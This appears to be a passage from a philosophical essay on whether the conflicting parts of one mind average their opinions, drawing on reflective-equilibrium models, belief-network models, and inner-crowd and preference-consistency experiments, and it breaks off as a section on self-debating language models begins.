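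Feldman and Hazlett argue that an ambivalent person may have no reason to end her ambivalence. They call someone ambivalent if she wants something, also wants its opposite, and doesn't judge either to be better. A woman might want to have a child because she would like to raise one and share her family's traditions, and also want not to have one because she values her freedom and worries about the life the child would have. Having a child would be good in some ways and bad in others, so both desires are fitting, and if she lost either, she would be missing something that matters. Whether or not there are moral facts, this argument counts against a general duty to seek inner agreement.

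Feldman and Hazlett give four situations in which it is reasonable for someone not to judge one option better: the options seem equally good, their values seem impossible to compare, the question is too complicated for her to answer, or the choice would change the values she needs to judge it by. Aneri is in the last situation. Unlike Pettigrew, they would let her act without first deciding which job is better. They point out that someone who flips a coin over a cream éclair has made a choice and is still ambivalent about it.

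They also think Frankfurt's remedy can do more harm than the conflict it is meant to resolve. A woman who dismisses her wish for a child as something her parents put into her head may still have the wish and also feel alienated from it. If she is committed both to her independence and to continuing her family line, siding wholly with one means betraying the other. Averaging would avoid that betrayal but might weaken both commitments, and there is no option halfway between having a child and not having one.

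Their case against wholeheartedness is less convincing where it depends on the consequences. In the draft, Sergio half loves his boyfriend David and half wants to leave him. If being wholehearted meant leaving, Sergio would be miserably lonely, so he is better off ambivalent. But he might be even better off if he came to love David without reservation. Also, some unresolved conflicts don't reflect a real difficulty in the choice. Someone who can't decide about the éclair because she has never looked into how unhealthy it is could settle the matter by finding out.

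## The view that reflection fits principles and judgments to each other

A person trying to resolve a conflict among her values knows how strongly she feels about each side, and she has some idea of which of her views support or contradict one another. The search for reflective equilibrium depends on this second kind of information, which averaging ignores. Philosophers long described that search only loosely, and some doubted that anyone could make it precise. Researchers have now built formal models of it. Like many averaging models, these reach a stable state, but often one that averaging couldn't reach.

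### A model with seven sentences

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) represents a topic as a fixed pool of sentences and their negations, some of which imply others. An agent's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and her theory is a set of principles from the same pool. Her theory must be consistent, but her commitments can conflict as long as she never accepts both a sentence and its negation. She does not need a view on every question.

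Their main example uses seven sentences with no subject matter. To make them easier to follow, suppose they are about what the woman who buys pork should eat:

1. Food is acceptable exactly when producing it involves no avoidable cruelty.
2. Food is acceptable whenever it is customary.
3. Meat grown in a laboratory is acceptable.
4. Factory-farmed pork is unacceptable.
5. Beans are acceptable.
6. Factory-farmed eggs are acceptable.
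7. Honey is acceptable.

Given how factory farms work, the cruelty principle implies that laboratory meat and beans are acceptable but the pork and eggs aren't. It leaves honey open, since it's unclear whether bees suffer. The custom principle implies that beans, eggs, honey and pork are acceptable. It leaves laboratory meat open, because hardly anyone eats it yet.

Beisbart and colleagues score the agent's outlook in three ways. Account measures how well her theory matches her commitments. She loses 1 point for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each thing it implies that she hasn't accepted. Systematicity rewards a theory that implies a lot from few principles. Faithfulness measures how many of her starting commitments she has kept. With seven sentences, the formulas are:

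account = 1 − (points lost / 7)²

systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / number of sentences implied)²

faithfulness = 1 − (starting commitments lost / 7)²

The implied sentences include the principles themselves. In the example, the overall score is 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.1 × faithfulness. This is a weighted average of three scores for a whole outlook, not of the opinions themselves.

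The agent first keeps her commitments fixed and picks the theory with the best score, then keeps that theory fixed and picks the commitments with the best score. She repeats this until neither changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls and that the process always ends.

### A result that averaging could not give

Suppose the woman starts with the custom principle and thinks that laboratory meat and beans are acceptable but factory-farmed pork isn't. She has no view on eggs, honey or the cruelty principle. Her commitments conflict because pork is customary. Beisbart and colleagues give the outcome for this starting point, and their formulas show how she reaches it.

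If she adopts the custom principle as her whole theory, she loses 2.9 points on account, because it contradicts her view on pork, doesn't cover laboratory meat, and implies three things she hasn't accepted. She loses only 1.6 with the cruelty principle, because it contradicts only her belief in custom and implies two things she hasn't accepted. Each theory has a single principle, so both get full marks for systematicity. The overall scores are 0.940 for custom and 0.982 for cruelty. No other theory scores higher than cruelty, so she chooses it.

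She then revises her commitments. If she accepts everything the cruelty principle implies except that custom is wrong, she scores 0.993. If she also gives up custom, she loses one starting commitment but scores 0.998. She therefore rejects custom, accepts the cruelty principle and concludes that factory-farmed eggs are unacceptable. Her theory and commitments now match exactly, and the process stops.

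With 1 for accepting a sentence, −1 for rejecting it and 0 for having no view, her view on custom has gone from 1 to −1 and her view on eggs from 0 to −1. If every part of her had started with her initial views, averaging the parts' views on each question would have changed nothing, since an average stays within the range of its inputs. She has also adopted a new principle because it accounts for judgments she already held.

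The result still depends on the weights. By giving up custom, she gains 1/49 of the weight on account and loses 1/49 of the weight on faithfulness, so she does it only if account has the larger weight. If the two weights were swapped, she would end up accepting both principles even though they contradict each other, and the process would stop there. Beisbart and colleagues make a similar point about the complaint, which they attribute to Richard Brandt among others, that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. In their model, how conservative it is depends on the weight on faithfulness.

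### Two equilibria from one starting point

Suppose the woman starts without any principles. She thinks factory-farmed pork is unacceptable and the other four foods are acceptable. The custom and cruelty principles then fit her judgments equally well, and the model breaks the tie at random.

If chance favours custom, her first theory combines the custom principle with a separate principle that laboratory meat is acceptable. She changes her mind about pork to fit this theory. She then drops the separate principle because the theory scores better without it, and finally drops her view on laboratory meat because the theory no longer implies it. If chance favours cruelty, she comes to reject eggs and ends up with no view on honey.

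With the same starting judgments and method, she can end up either approving of factory-farmed pork or rejecting both factory-farmed pork and factory-farmed eggs. Averaging the two outcomes would be a poor compromise. She would accept beans, half accept laboratory meat and honey, and have no view on pork, eggs or either principle. Even if she counted the half-acceptances as full ones, her best score would be about 0.97, compared with 0.99 for either equilibrium.

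She also gives up her view on laboratory meat only because her theory implies nothing about it. This is odd, since nothing contradicted the view, and many people would think it reasonable to keep such a judgment. Giving faithfulness more weight could lead her to keep it, but might also lead her to keep judgments she ought to give up.

Beisbart and colleagues ran the process from 500 random sets of starting commitments about the same seven sentences. In 95 per cent of runs, the agent reached the highest score available from her starting point. In 75 per cent of those runs, her theory implied all her commitments and nothing else. When they instead used the four starting points from their examples and varied the weights at random, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent. So the process usually succeeds by its own standard, at least on a small problem.

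The model would be hard for a person to follow. With only seven sentences, she would have 2,187 possible sets of commitments to compare, because she can accept, reject or have no view on each sentence. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest letting the agent change at most one commitment at a time. Lohse (2024), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, avoids the difficulty by treating reflective equilibrium as a test of whether beliefs are justified, however the person came to hold them. On that reading, the model can be correct even if nobody reflects this way, but it then provides no evidence about how people's values change.

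### Agreement within a person and between people

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that people's views can't converge with each other unless each person's own views converge, but that even then people may still disagree because they had different starting points. They noted that some would count this against reflective equilibrium, since one might expect a good method to lead careful people to agree.

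Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model to find out when it would. Their agents meet cases one at a time, as philosophers do with thought experiments. Each case is a string of answers to yes/no questions. For a farm, the questions might be whether the animals go outdoors, have room to move, get veterinary care and stay with their young. YYYN is a farm where all of these are true except the last.

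A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the largest share of answers on which another case can differ from the central one and still count as acceptable. If the central case is YYYN and the tolerance is 0.25, the principle accepts every farm that differs from YYYN in at most one of its four answers.

The agent has intuitions that some cases are acceptable or unacceptable. If it has no intuition about a case, or its intuition agrees with the principle, it follows the principle. If the two conflict, the agent can suppress the intuition, postpone the case, move the principle's centre or change the principle's tolerance.

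For example, suppose two agents start with the principle just described, and both feel that NYYY is acceptable. The principle excludes NYYY because it differs from the centre in two answers. One agent moves the centre to YYYY and the other moves it to NYYN, and either change brings NYYY within the tolerance. They then consider YYNY, about which neither has an intuition. The first agent accepts it because it differs from YYYY in only one answer. The second rejects it because it differs from NYYN in three. They disagree even though they started with the same principle and the same intuition, and neither made a mistake.

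Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the model so that every agent reaches an equilibrium. Agents never reconsider a judgment once they have made it, and a postponed case comes back without its intuition. Even so, there are many equilibria to reach. With n questions there are 2ⁿ cases that could be the centre, and n − 1 tolerances between accepting nothing and accepting everything. That makes

(n − 1)2ⁿ

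possible equilibria, or 128 for the five questions in their simulations. If all were equally likely, two agents would have a 1 in 128 chance of reaching the same one. Requiring a single principle of this kind already rules out nearly all of the roughly 4.3 billion ways to sort 32 cases into acceptable and unacceptable.

They then simulated groups of ten agents who reflected separately. When the agents started with different principles, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. Even the best average result for these groups showed less agreement than the worst for groups that shared a starting principle. But sharing a principle didn't guarantee agreement, and the agents diverged more when they had intuitions about more cases, since each conflict gave them another choice to make.

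Agents who mostly changed their tolerance agreed most often. If they never moved the centre, they had only four possible outcomes. But some of them lowered their tolerance so far that they accepted no cases. Agents who mostly moved the centre did about as well as agents who chose among the options at random until around half of all cases came with intuitions, and did better above that level.

The groups did best when the agents shared a starting principle, the same habits for resolving conflicts, a ranking of which features mattered, the same proportion of intuitions and the same order of cases. Even then, small amounts of chance could separate the agents, such as when an agent moved the centre in 94 per cent of conflicts and used each of the other three options 2 per cent of the time. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried making the intuitions systematic, so that a case needed a particular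 feature to seem acceptable. This helped only when no more than about a tenth of cases came with intuitions.

The agents' final principles usually didn't overlap substantially either, even when the agents started with the same principle and considered the cases in the same order. Baumgaertner and Lassiter counted two principles as overlapping substantially if they had the same tolerance and their centres differed in at most two of the five answers.

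They argue that their simplifications favour the method, so real people should find a shared equilibrium even harder to reach. It is plausible that people would find it harder to reach any equilibrium, but less plausible that they would find it harder to reach the same one. Their agents can't reconsider, so an accidental early choice limits everything that follows. A person who later noticed that she had moved her principle in an arbitrary direction could go back and change it.

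Their agents also never talk to one another. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who did would agree much more often, and they point to how courts follow earlier decisions. If so, much of the moral agreement between people may come from the kind of social influence that opinion models describe, rather than from each person's reflection.

Lohse uses the model of Beisbart and colleagues to ask when citizens with different moral outlooks would all be justified in accepting the same conception of justice. John Rawls assumed that each outlook would have to support the shared conception, not merely be compatible with it. Lohse's simulations fit this assumption, though he describes them as a benchmark because they are so idealised. If the assumption is right, people with very different outlooks could agree on a conception of justice, but only if something in each outlook already supported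 it.

### Networks of beliefs

Another group of models, developed by psychologists, physicists and engineers, represents one person's beliefs as a network. The nodes are beliefs, or concepts that beliefs connect, rather than people as in an opinion model. In *Emergence of simple and complex contagion dynamics from weighted belief networks* (Aiyappa, Flammini and Ahn, 2024), the nodes are concepts, and a belief is a link between two of them with a strength from −1 to 1.

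In their example, a tennis fan admires Roger Federer and detests match fixing. He has a positive link between Federer and "good", a negative link between match fixing and "good", and a negative link between Federer and match fixing. The three beliefs form a triangle, and they fit together because their product is positive. For a whole network, Aiyappa and colleagues define internal dissonance as

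D = −(the average of b₁b₂b₃ over all triangles),

where b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the three beliefs in a triangle. If the fan's beliefs are all at full strength, D is −1, the lowest possible value. If he then comes to believe that Federer fixed matches, one negative link turns positive and D rises to 1.

When someone else expresses a belief to him, he updates his own. In a network with only one triangle, the rule is

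new b₁ = old b₁ + α × (the other person's b₁) + β × b₂b₃.

Here α is the strength of social influence and β is the strength of the drive for coherence. The model limits results to the range from −1 to 1.

The last term makes the model very different from averaging. Suppose the fan likes Federer only slightly, at 0.2, but is fairly sure that match fixing is bad and that Federer has nothing to do with it, both at −0.9. If α is 0, the other person only brings up the subject. With β at 1, the coherence term adds 0.81, which raises the fan's liking for Federer to the maximum of 1, even though none of his beliefs was above 0.2 before.

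The accusation creates dissonance, which the fan can reduce by rejecting the accusation, thinking less of Federer or deciding that match fixing isn't so bad. If all his beliefs are at full strength, the model pushes him equally hard towards each option. A reasonable person would want to know how good the evidence was, but the formula can represent evidence only as another person's influence.

Coherence also doesn't determine a single outcome. Four of the eight possible patterns of positive and negative links in a triangle are coherent. In simulations, Aiyappa and colleagues surrounded one person with neighbours whose beliefs never changed. A few neighbours with coherent beliefs could often change his mind if his own beliefs were incoherent. If his beliefs were already coherent, he resisted a different coherent set until enough neighbours held it.

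In *Emergence of Stereotypes and Affective Polarization from Belief Network Dynamics*, Seckin, Aiyappa and colleagues (2026) extended these models by letting each conversation also prompt the listener to revise a related belief. They divided a simulated population into two groups, gave everyone fixed loyalties, and started them with almost no opinion about lattes. By the end, both groups associated lattes with Group A. Members of Group A had come to like lattes and members of Group B to dislike them.

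Average dissonance fell while polarisation rose. As the two groups moved apart, each person's beliefs became more coherent around a stereotype that had no basis when the simulation began. Seckin and colleagues found this polarisation only when α was above 0.5 and β was above zero. A very strong drive for coherence weakened the polarisation, because people settled their beliefs before learning who belonged to which group.

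*Equilibrium and dynamics of a three-state opinion model* (Ferri, Díaz-Guilera and Sayama, 2026) models each person's beliefs as linked nodes, each of which can be for, against or neutral. A single cost function adds up disagreement between people and mismatches among each person's own beliefs. The paper compares beliefs linked in a ring, beliefs all linked to one another, and beliefs linked only to one core belief. Consensus broke down under enough random noise. Adding beliefs around a core kept raising the amount of noise that consensus could withstand, whereas in the other two arrangements the benefit levelled off. So even with the same drive for coherence, the pattern of links among beliefs affects how easily consensus breaks down.

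### When seeking coherence amounts to averaging

Averaging can itself be a way to reduce disagreement, as it was for the woman choosing a restaurant when her discomfort grew with the square of the distance. Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012), in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?*, give the general result. Suppose a person has a fixed internal opinion s and chooses an expressed opinion z to minimise

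(z − s)² + the sum of w_j(z − z_j)² over her neighbours,

where z_j is neighbour j's opinion and w_j, which is never negative, is how much she minds differing from it. The cost is lowest where its slope is zero, which gives

z = (s + the sum of w_j z_j) / (1 + the sum of w_j).

This is a weighted average with s as an anchor, as in Friedkin and Johnsen's rule. If each person keeps choosing her best response to the others, the opinions approach a single equilibrium.

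The same mathematics applies if z and z_j are the views of two parts of one mind. Seeking coherence then amounts to averaging if three conditions hold: the views lie on a continuous scale, linked views always fit together better when they are closer, and the penalty for a gap between them grows with the square of the gap.

Even then, averaging by the parts doesn't make the whole mind as coherent as possible. In an example from Bindel and colleagues, three people in a row have internal opinions of 0, 0.5 and 1, and each cares only about her immediate neighbours. At equilibrium they express opinions of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and their squared disagreements with their own internal opinions and with their neighbours add up to 3/8. Opinions of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 would lower the total to 1/3, but neither person at the ends has a reason to move that far by herself.

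If three parts of a mind behaved this way, a person who could set all their positions at once would put them closer together than they would settle on their own. The difference is small when influence is mutual. Bindel and colleagues prove that the parts' total cost is then at most 9/8 of the minimum. There is no such limit when influence runs in only one direction. If many parts follow a single part that ignores them, the total cost can be many times the minimum.

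When principles and judgments are linked by logic, fitting them to each other no longer amounts to averaging. The cruelty principle implies that factory-farmed eggs are unacceptable, but someone who rejects the principle can still object to the eggs for another reason, such as their effect on the environment. A squared gap would penalise her for rejecting the principle and accepting the conclusion, although the two are consistent. The implication rules out only one combination, which is accepting the principle and rejecting the conclusion.

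Negative ties, which favor opposition between two views, can also prevent averaging. Suppose one view starts at 0.2 and has an equally strong negative tie to another at 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the penalty for the tie is (z + 0.8)², where z is the first view's new value, the best z is (0.2 − 0.8)/2 = −0.3, which is outside the range between the two starting values.

Rewording one view as its negation can sometimes solve this. Someone whose support for custom is 0.8 has a support of −0.8 for the claim that custom doesn't matter, and −0.3 is an ordinary average of 0.2 and −0.8. The method works for a whole network if its beliefs form two groups, with positive ties within each group and negative ties between them. It fails if three beliefs all oppose one another, because rewording one of them makes its two ties positive but leaves the tie between the other two negative.

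Bizyaeva, Franci and Leonard (2023), in *Multi-topic belief formation through bifurcations over signed social networks*, observe that most models of several beliefs still rely on DeGroot-style averaging. Ye and colleagues' model is one of these. Bizyaeva and colleagues' model is nonlinear and allows negative ties between people and between beliefs. Depending on how these ties are arranged, beliefs can settle into any of several stable patterns or keep oscillating. An agent that responded to its own beliefs in this way might never reach a stable set of beliefs.

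### What the modellers decide in advance

A modeller who replaces averages with coherence can still choose the result. Beisbart and colleagues have to set the weights on account, systematicity and faithfulness, and they chose a penalty of 0.3, rather than, say, 1, for an implication the agent hasn't accepted. Aiyappa and colleagues choose α and β. In Ferri and colleagues' model, a parameter sets how much conviction a neutral belief carries. If that parameter is high enough and there is no noise, everyone ends up neutral.

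Some of these choices are easier to defend than the weights in an averaging model. Most people would agree that a theory should fit a person's judgments, while it's hard to say why one part of her mind should have 30 per cent of the influence. But people who value both fit and simplicity can still disagree about how much fit to give up for a simpler theory, and the woman's view on laboratory meat depended on that choice.

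The models also fix in advance most of what she has to think about. Beisbart and colleagues' model includes every sentence and implication from the start. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents meet new cases, but the questions that describe a case never change. The concepts in Aiyappa and colleagues' networks are also fixed. Betz and Kyle Richardson have since studied language models, which can produce sentences of their own.

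A coherence model can show why the woman who compared animals with newborns might raise her figure for animal pain, once the pool contains her judgment about newborns and an argument connecting it to animals. It can't show how she came to think of newborns or how she recognised that the two cases were alike.

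## Whether the parts of one mind are separate enough to average

The coherence models depend on how well a person's views fit together, not on how many parts of her hold each one. An averaging model, by contrast, needs separate holders for the opinions it combines. Committee members are separate in several ways that help averaging work, but subagents and time-slices are separate in only some of these ways.

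| | People | Subagents | Selves at different times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Each has seen different things | They share nearly all of it | Later selves have more, minus what they forget |
| Errors | Partly independent | Mostly the same | More independent as time passes |
| Weights | Each person sets her own | Probably the whole person sets them | Each self sets its own, but past selves can't change theirs |
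| Refusing influence | They can ignore others or leave | They can resist but not leave | Later selves can drop old plans, but past selves can't object |
| After agreement | Both people remain | Two parts may become one | The earlier self has already gone |

Averaging the views of parts with the same memories avoids the problem of Bradley's two observers, each of whom had missed what the other saw. But such parts also have less reason to defer to each other, since neither knows anything the other doesn't. Selves at different times are less equal, because a person's present beliefs usually take account of what she knew earlier, which is why Pettigrew averages only her utilities. On questions of fact, this favours the view of reflection as reasoning.

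Pettigrew's use of averaging fits a single mind better than DeGroot's because of where the weights come from. In DeGroot's model, each committee member decides how far to trust each of the others. A person's desires don't assign weights to one another, so the person has a single set of weights, as on Frankfurt's account. That is enough for her to make a decision, but not to make her desires converge.

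Some parts of a mind seem able to refuse influence, like the protectors that keep Eric from disagreeing with anyone. Accounts based on bargaining and vetoes describe such parts better than averaging does. But a part can't leave the mind it belongs to. Friends who can't agree about dinner can eat at different restaurants, while Bob's two preferences both apply to the same meal. A later self can abandon an earlier one's plans unless something external, like Fernando's binding agreement, prevents it.

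Two committee members who come to agree still count as two people, and either can later change her mind. But if a subagent is only a set of aims and judgments, two subagents that come to share all of them become one, which can change the average. Suppose three parts of a woman put the importance of a fish's pain at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. With equal weights they average 0.4, but if the two that agree are really one part, the average is 0.5. This problem favours the coherence models, because their results don't depend on the number of parts.

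That leaves errors, which researchers have measured.

### How much a person can gain by asking herself again

Averaging makes estimates more accurate when their errors partly cancel. Suppose n estimates each have a variance of s², meaning that s² is their average squared distance from the value they scatter around. Suppose also that any two of them have a correlation of r, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The variance of their sum is made up of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

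s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

More estimates shrink the second term but not the first. If r is 0.6, averaging two estimates from one person leaves a variance of 0.8s², averaging ten leaves 0.64s², and no number of estimates brings it below 0.6s². Two people whose errors are unrelated do better with one estimate each, which leaves 0.5s². In general, averaging endless estimates from one person reduces the variance as much as averaging one estimate each from 1/r independent people, or about 1.67 people when r is 0.6.

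The average of many people's guesses is usually more accurate than one person's guess, even if that person has a very good record. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* describes a similar but smaller benefit from averaging two guesses from the same person.

Edward Vul and Harold Pashler reported the best-known experiment on averaging one person's guesses in *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008). They asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked them again, some immediately and others three weeks later. In both groups, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. An immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as a guess from someone else would have, and a delayed one about a third as much.

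The psychologists Herzog and Hertwig (2014) think the delay helped because people forgot their first guess and the knowledge they had used to make it. Consistent with this explanation, people with smaller working memories gain more from averaging their own guesses. However, according to a later review, a registered replication by Steegen et al. (2014) did not find the benefit of delay.

Arguing with oneself might achieve the same result without the wait. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. About half of the students then guessed again. The others assumed their first guess was wrong, thought of reasons why, considered whether it was too early or too late, and guessed again from this new point of view.

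Averaging a student's two guesses improved accuracy by 0.3 percentage points for students who simply guessed again and by 4.1 points for those who argued with themselves. Averaging a student's first guess with another student's would have improved it by 7.1 points. The gains depended on how often the two guesses fell on opposite sides of the true date. If an event happened in 1750, guesses of 1730 and 1780 average 1755, which is closer than either. Guesses of 1770 and 1790 average 1780, which is no better than picking one at random. The guesses fell on opposite sides 8 per cent of the time when students guessed again, 14 per cent when they argued with themselves, and 18 per cent when the second guess came from someone else.

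Critics objected to how Herzog and Hertwig measured accuracy. Herzog and Hertwig used each student's median gain over the 40 questions, so a student who repeated her first answer more than half the time would score zero even if she gained on all the rest. Students who simply guessed again were more likely to repeat themselves, and the critics found no difference between the groups when they used measures that avoid this problem. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) defended their method in a reply. Both sides accept that averaging one's own guesses helps, and disagree only about whether arguing with oneself adds anything.

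### A million guesses at a casino

Much larger samples come from a Dutch casino chain, which invited visitors in 2013, 2014 and 2015 to guess how many objects were in a giant champagne glass. The closest guess each year won €100,000. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed nearly 1.2 million of these guesses in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*. Around 60,000 people a year guessed more than once.

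Very high guesses were common, so the researchers measured errors on a logarithmic scale. In 2013, the mean squared error was 3.12 for people's first guesses, 2.73 for their second and 2.47 for the average of the two. Additional guesses helped less and less. The average of ten guesses from one person was as accurate as the average of single guesses from between 1.6 and 2 people, depending on the year and the sample, and averaging infinitely many guesses from one person would have been hardly more accurate.

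Some of this gain came from people getting better at the task. When van Dolder and van den Assem shuffled the order of each person's guesses to remove that effect, averaging endless guesses from one person was only as accurate as averaging single guesses from about 1.5 people. By the formula above, that gives an r of about two-thirds, which means that about two-thirds of the variation in guesses came from lasting differences between people, such as a tendency to misjudge volume, and the rest from chance variation within each person.

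A person's guesses were more independent when she waited between them. The correlation between her first two guesses was above 0.8 if she entered them together and about 0.5 if she made them several weeks apart. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that, even with unlimited delays, averaging endless guesses from one person would be no more accurate than averaging one guess each from two people. People chose how long to wait, so those who waited may have differed in other ways. The competitions also lasted only seven weeks. A woman's errors at twenty and at sixty could be much less alike, and averaging her selves at those ages would then make more sense than averaging the parts of her mind on a single afternoon.

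Averaging doesn't remove an error that most people share. In 2015, the geometric average of all 407,622 guesses was 86 per cent too high, and it was more accurate than only about half of the individual guesses. The ordinary average was about ten times the true number because some guesses were enormous.

### Whether the mind does the averaging

In all these studies, the researchers did the averaging. Herzog and Hertwig offer it as a technique people can learn and don't claim that anyone uses it spontaneously. In their later experiments, people who had deliberately contradicted themselves were more likely to combine their two estimates instead of trying to pick the better one. The casino visitors could have averaged their earlier guesses before guessing again. Their later guesses improved, but by less than if they had averaged.

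The gains from combining one person's guesses are some evidence that a mind doesn't average its opinions automatically. If a person's first guess were already an average of everything relevant in their mind, their second would usually repeat it, and combining the two would gain nothing. Herzog and Hertwig describe a second guess as another draw from the range of answers a person finds plausible. On that description, the mind samples its opinions one at a time and leaves most of them out of any single answer. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a mind that averaged perfectly but made random errors in reporting the result would produce similar gains.

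These experiments also had a true answer to compare the guesses with. The champagne glass held 12,564 objects in 2013, but no one can measure how much a fish's pain matters. A woman who put a number on it every week for a year could still average her answers. By the same formula, the average would be steadier than any one of them, but it would be an estimate of what she usually thinks.

Whether averaging her answers would also give her a better view depends on why they varied. If she said 0.3 when tired and 0.6 when rested, averaging might remove some noise. But if she moved from 0.3 to 0.6 after reading about fishes' nervous systems, averaging would undo part of what she had learned. In the casino data, both chance variation and learning made guesses differ, and van Dolder and van den Assem could separate the two only because they knew the right answer.

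### One person's choices as votes

Preferences can be studied even where there is no right answer, because people often choose differently when they face the same pair of options again. Regenwetter and Popova (2011), in *Consensus with oneself*, treated each repeated choice as a vote. They searched laboratory data for majority cycles, in which someone usually picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. They also looked for cases where majority rule disagreed with the Borda count, a voting method that scores options by their place in each ranking.

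A person's choices can form a majority cycle without the person ever being inconsistent. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of an academic who meets a student three times a week and always picks the meeting place closest to where she has just taught. Her ranking of an alumni centre (A), a business library (B) and a coffee shop (C) is ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. Over many weeks she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, in each case two-thirds of the time, so her student suspects that she is irrational even though she has a clear ranking every day.

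Regenwetter and colleagues use a stricter test. If a person always has some consistent ranking, even one that changes from moment to moment, then for any three options

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1,

where P(A over B) is how often she picks A over B. For the academic, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1. Another academic in their example picks A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time but A over C only 70 per cent of the time. The sum is 1.1, so he must sometimes lack a consistent ranking, although his choices look far more orderly than hers.

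Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that some people's choices violate transitivity, meaning that they choose A over B and B over C, but C over A. Eight students chose between pairs of five gambles, seeing each pair 20 times. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne found only one of the violations statistically significant, and that few of the hundreds of papers citing Tversky mention this. They also tested 107 sets of choices pooled across people and found only four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce. Rieskamp and colleagues likewise found little evidence of majority cycles, according to *Boundedly rational expected utility theory*. A Bayesian reanalysis by Myung and colleagues supported Tversky, though Regenwetter and colleagues object that it left out models in which a person's ranking varies.

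Reliable cycles would be a problem for averaging. If a person gives each option a single averaged score, the scores put the options in a fixed order, and only random slips can make her depart from it. Voting among the parts of a mind can produce a cycle even at a single moment, as *Sources of transitivity* points out for the different dimensions on which someone values her options. Suppose a woman compares three jobs by pay, interest and free time, and prefers whichever job does better on at least two of the three:

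| | Pay | Interest | Free time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Job B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| Job C | Worst | Best | Middle |

She prefers job A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she instead gave three points for best, two for middle and one for worst, and averaged the points, the jobs would tie. *Voting paradox with a single voter* argues that such cycles can be justified.

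The rarity of cycles is therefore only weak evidence for averaging. Voters don't average their preferences before they vote, yet Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues report in *Behavioural social choice* that surveys and ballots also contain virtually no majority cycles. Cycles are unlikely in a group or a mind unless the rankings differ in a particular pattern.

How much a person's choices vary may be more informative. If the parts of her mind had averaged to agreement, she would make the same choice every time, apart from slips. Regenwetter and colleagues attribute the variation to changes in her preferences. Birnbaum argues instead that the person has one true ranking throughout each block of trials and that variation within the block is random error. A third possibility is that her preferences drift. In Regenwetter and colleagues' data, the choices of eight of the 18 participants departed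 significantly from the independence their model assumes.

*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* tested people with damage to a region at the front of the brain that helps assign value to options. They chose between two of five items at a time, 15 times for each pair. Their preferences changed more than usual but still formed a consistent ranking at any one time. This fits a mind that switches between rankings better than one in which competing parts each decide some of the pairs.

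Experimenters also have to work to get independent choices from one person. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, recommend placing unrelated decoy questions between the real ones so that people don't remember and repeat their earlier answers. Researchers can often get independent answers from different people just by questioning them separately.

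### Beliefs that never meet

In bounded confidence models, people ignore opinions too far from their own, so distant opinions in a group stay apart. One person's beliefs can also fail to influence each other, but often because the person never considers them together. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1982 that he used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used different beliefs on different occasions, and corrected the conflict once he noticed it.

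Philosophers call such beliefs compartmentalised or fragmented. They resemble the separate camps in Hegselmann and Krause's model, where opinions stop influencing each other because they are far apart. In a compartmentalised mind, the cause and effect may be reversed, and opinions can stay far apart because they rarely come up together. A woman might put the importance of a pig's pain at 0.2 when planning dinner and at 0.8 when visiting a friend's pet pig, without ever comparing the two.

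An experiment could distinguish these explanations. Researchers could ask people how much a pig's pain matters while they plan a meal, and again some days later while they read about pigs as pets. They would then show a randomly chosen half of the participants their two answers side by side, and a few weeks later ask everyone again in each setting. The other half would show how much answers change without the comparison, since extreme answers tend to become less extreme when people answer the same question again.

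Suppose the parts of a mind follow bounded confidence with a threshold of 0.4. Someone who answered 0.4 and 0.6 would move to 0.5 in both settings, but someone who answered 0.2 and 0.8 would keep both answers even after seeing them together. If her beliefs were only compartmentalised, seeing them together should make at least one of them move. No averaging rule could explain her ending at 0.9 in both settings, because that is outside the range she started with. People with a wide gap between their answers may be unusual in other ways, so researchers would do better to create the gap themselves, for example by giving some participants stronger arguments in one setting than in the other.

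In the trolley experiments that Kumar and May discuss, people's verdict on pushing the man affected their usually more lenient verdict on diverting the trolley. Even opposite verdicts can apparently influence each other once a person has both cases in mind, which is hard to reconcile with a strict threshold. But the two verdicts are about different acts, and nobody has shown how to measure the distance between them.

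## What language models that debate with themselves show

Researchers can run one language model, a system that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, as several debaters that share everything the model has learned. They can also rerun a question to see how much the answers vary by chance. This is close to an experiment that nobody can run on a person: copying her mind, asking the copies how much a pig's pain matters, and checking whether they do better by voting or by arguing. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the result often reads like a conversation.

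Copies of one model, like the parts of a mind, all have the same evidence. But a debate normally changes only what the copies write in that conversation, and a new copy starts where the old ones did. To change the model itself, researchers have to train it further.

### Consistent authors, inconsistent model

A model that learns from many people's writing may combine their opinions before anyone asks it a question. If most authors assert a sentence, the model will tend to assert it too. This can go wrong even when every author is consistent, as with these three:

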